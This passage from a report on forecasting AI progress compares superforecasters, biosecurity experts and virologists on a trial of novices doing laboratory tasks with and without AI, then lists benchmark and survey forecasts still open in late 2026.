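The forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted what share of each group of novices would complete all three of the main tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (for the novices with AI, comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave p = 0.24). When Parry and colleagues redrew the sample many times, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws.

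A broader measure also favours the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions from the trial. Of the 15 best forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the three groups had been equally good, the expected numbers would have been about six superforecasters, six biosecurity experts and three virologists. The 12 questions all came from one trial, so they are far from independent.

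The virologists' error was larger mostly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI, expecting nearly a third to succeed. The two groups' medians imply similar effects from AI, raising the success rate by about ten percentage points for the virologists and about eight for the superforecasters. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, or misjudged how much a person can learn in eight weeks with little instruction.

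The trial measured people using AI in a laboratory, not an AI system answering test questions, so it isn't a benchmark result. A model can give a correct answer that a novice fails to put into practice. The result also favored whichever group forecast lower, just as the XPT results favored whichever group forecast higher. The trial weakens the case that domain experts forecast AI better in general, but it is weak evidence about who forecasts benchmark scores better.

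### What falls due next

Several forecasts remain open in October 2026. LEAP's questions on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard and METR's 80% horizon run until the end of December. The median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard is already certain to be too low, but we don't yet know by how much. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median for METR's 80% horizon, so the result is unlikely to show which group was more accurate unless their ranges differ. The questions about eight-hour tasks may stay open for years.

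The 2026 round of AI Digest's survey is also unresolved. It closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Like the 2025 round, it was open to anyone. The median forecasts in 2025 were about right on benchmarks, and the 2026 results will show whether they are again. The results won't show whether superforecasters beat AI researchers unless the organisers identify members of both groups among the respondents.

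The institute has so far compared single LEAP results with the panel's medians and has not published accuracy scores for its groups. It plans to continue the surveys through 2028, and Murphy and colleagues intend to compare the accuracy of different kinds of expert as more questions resolve. They pay participants partly for accuracy, so they should eventually be able to report the computer scientists' accuracy separately.

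The institute has announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for ForecastBench in autumn 2026, along with questions answered with a range instead of a single probability. The new forecasts would replace the two-year-old human baseline. Meeting Good Judgment's other objection would also require letting the superforecasters work in teams and update their answers.
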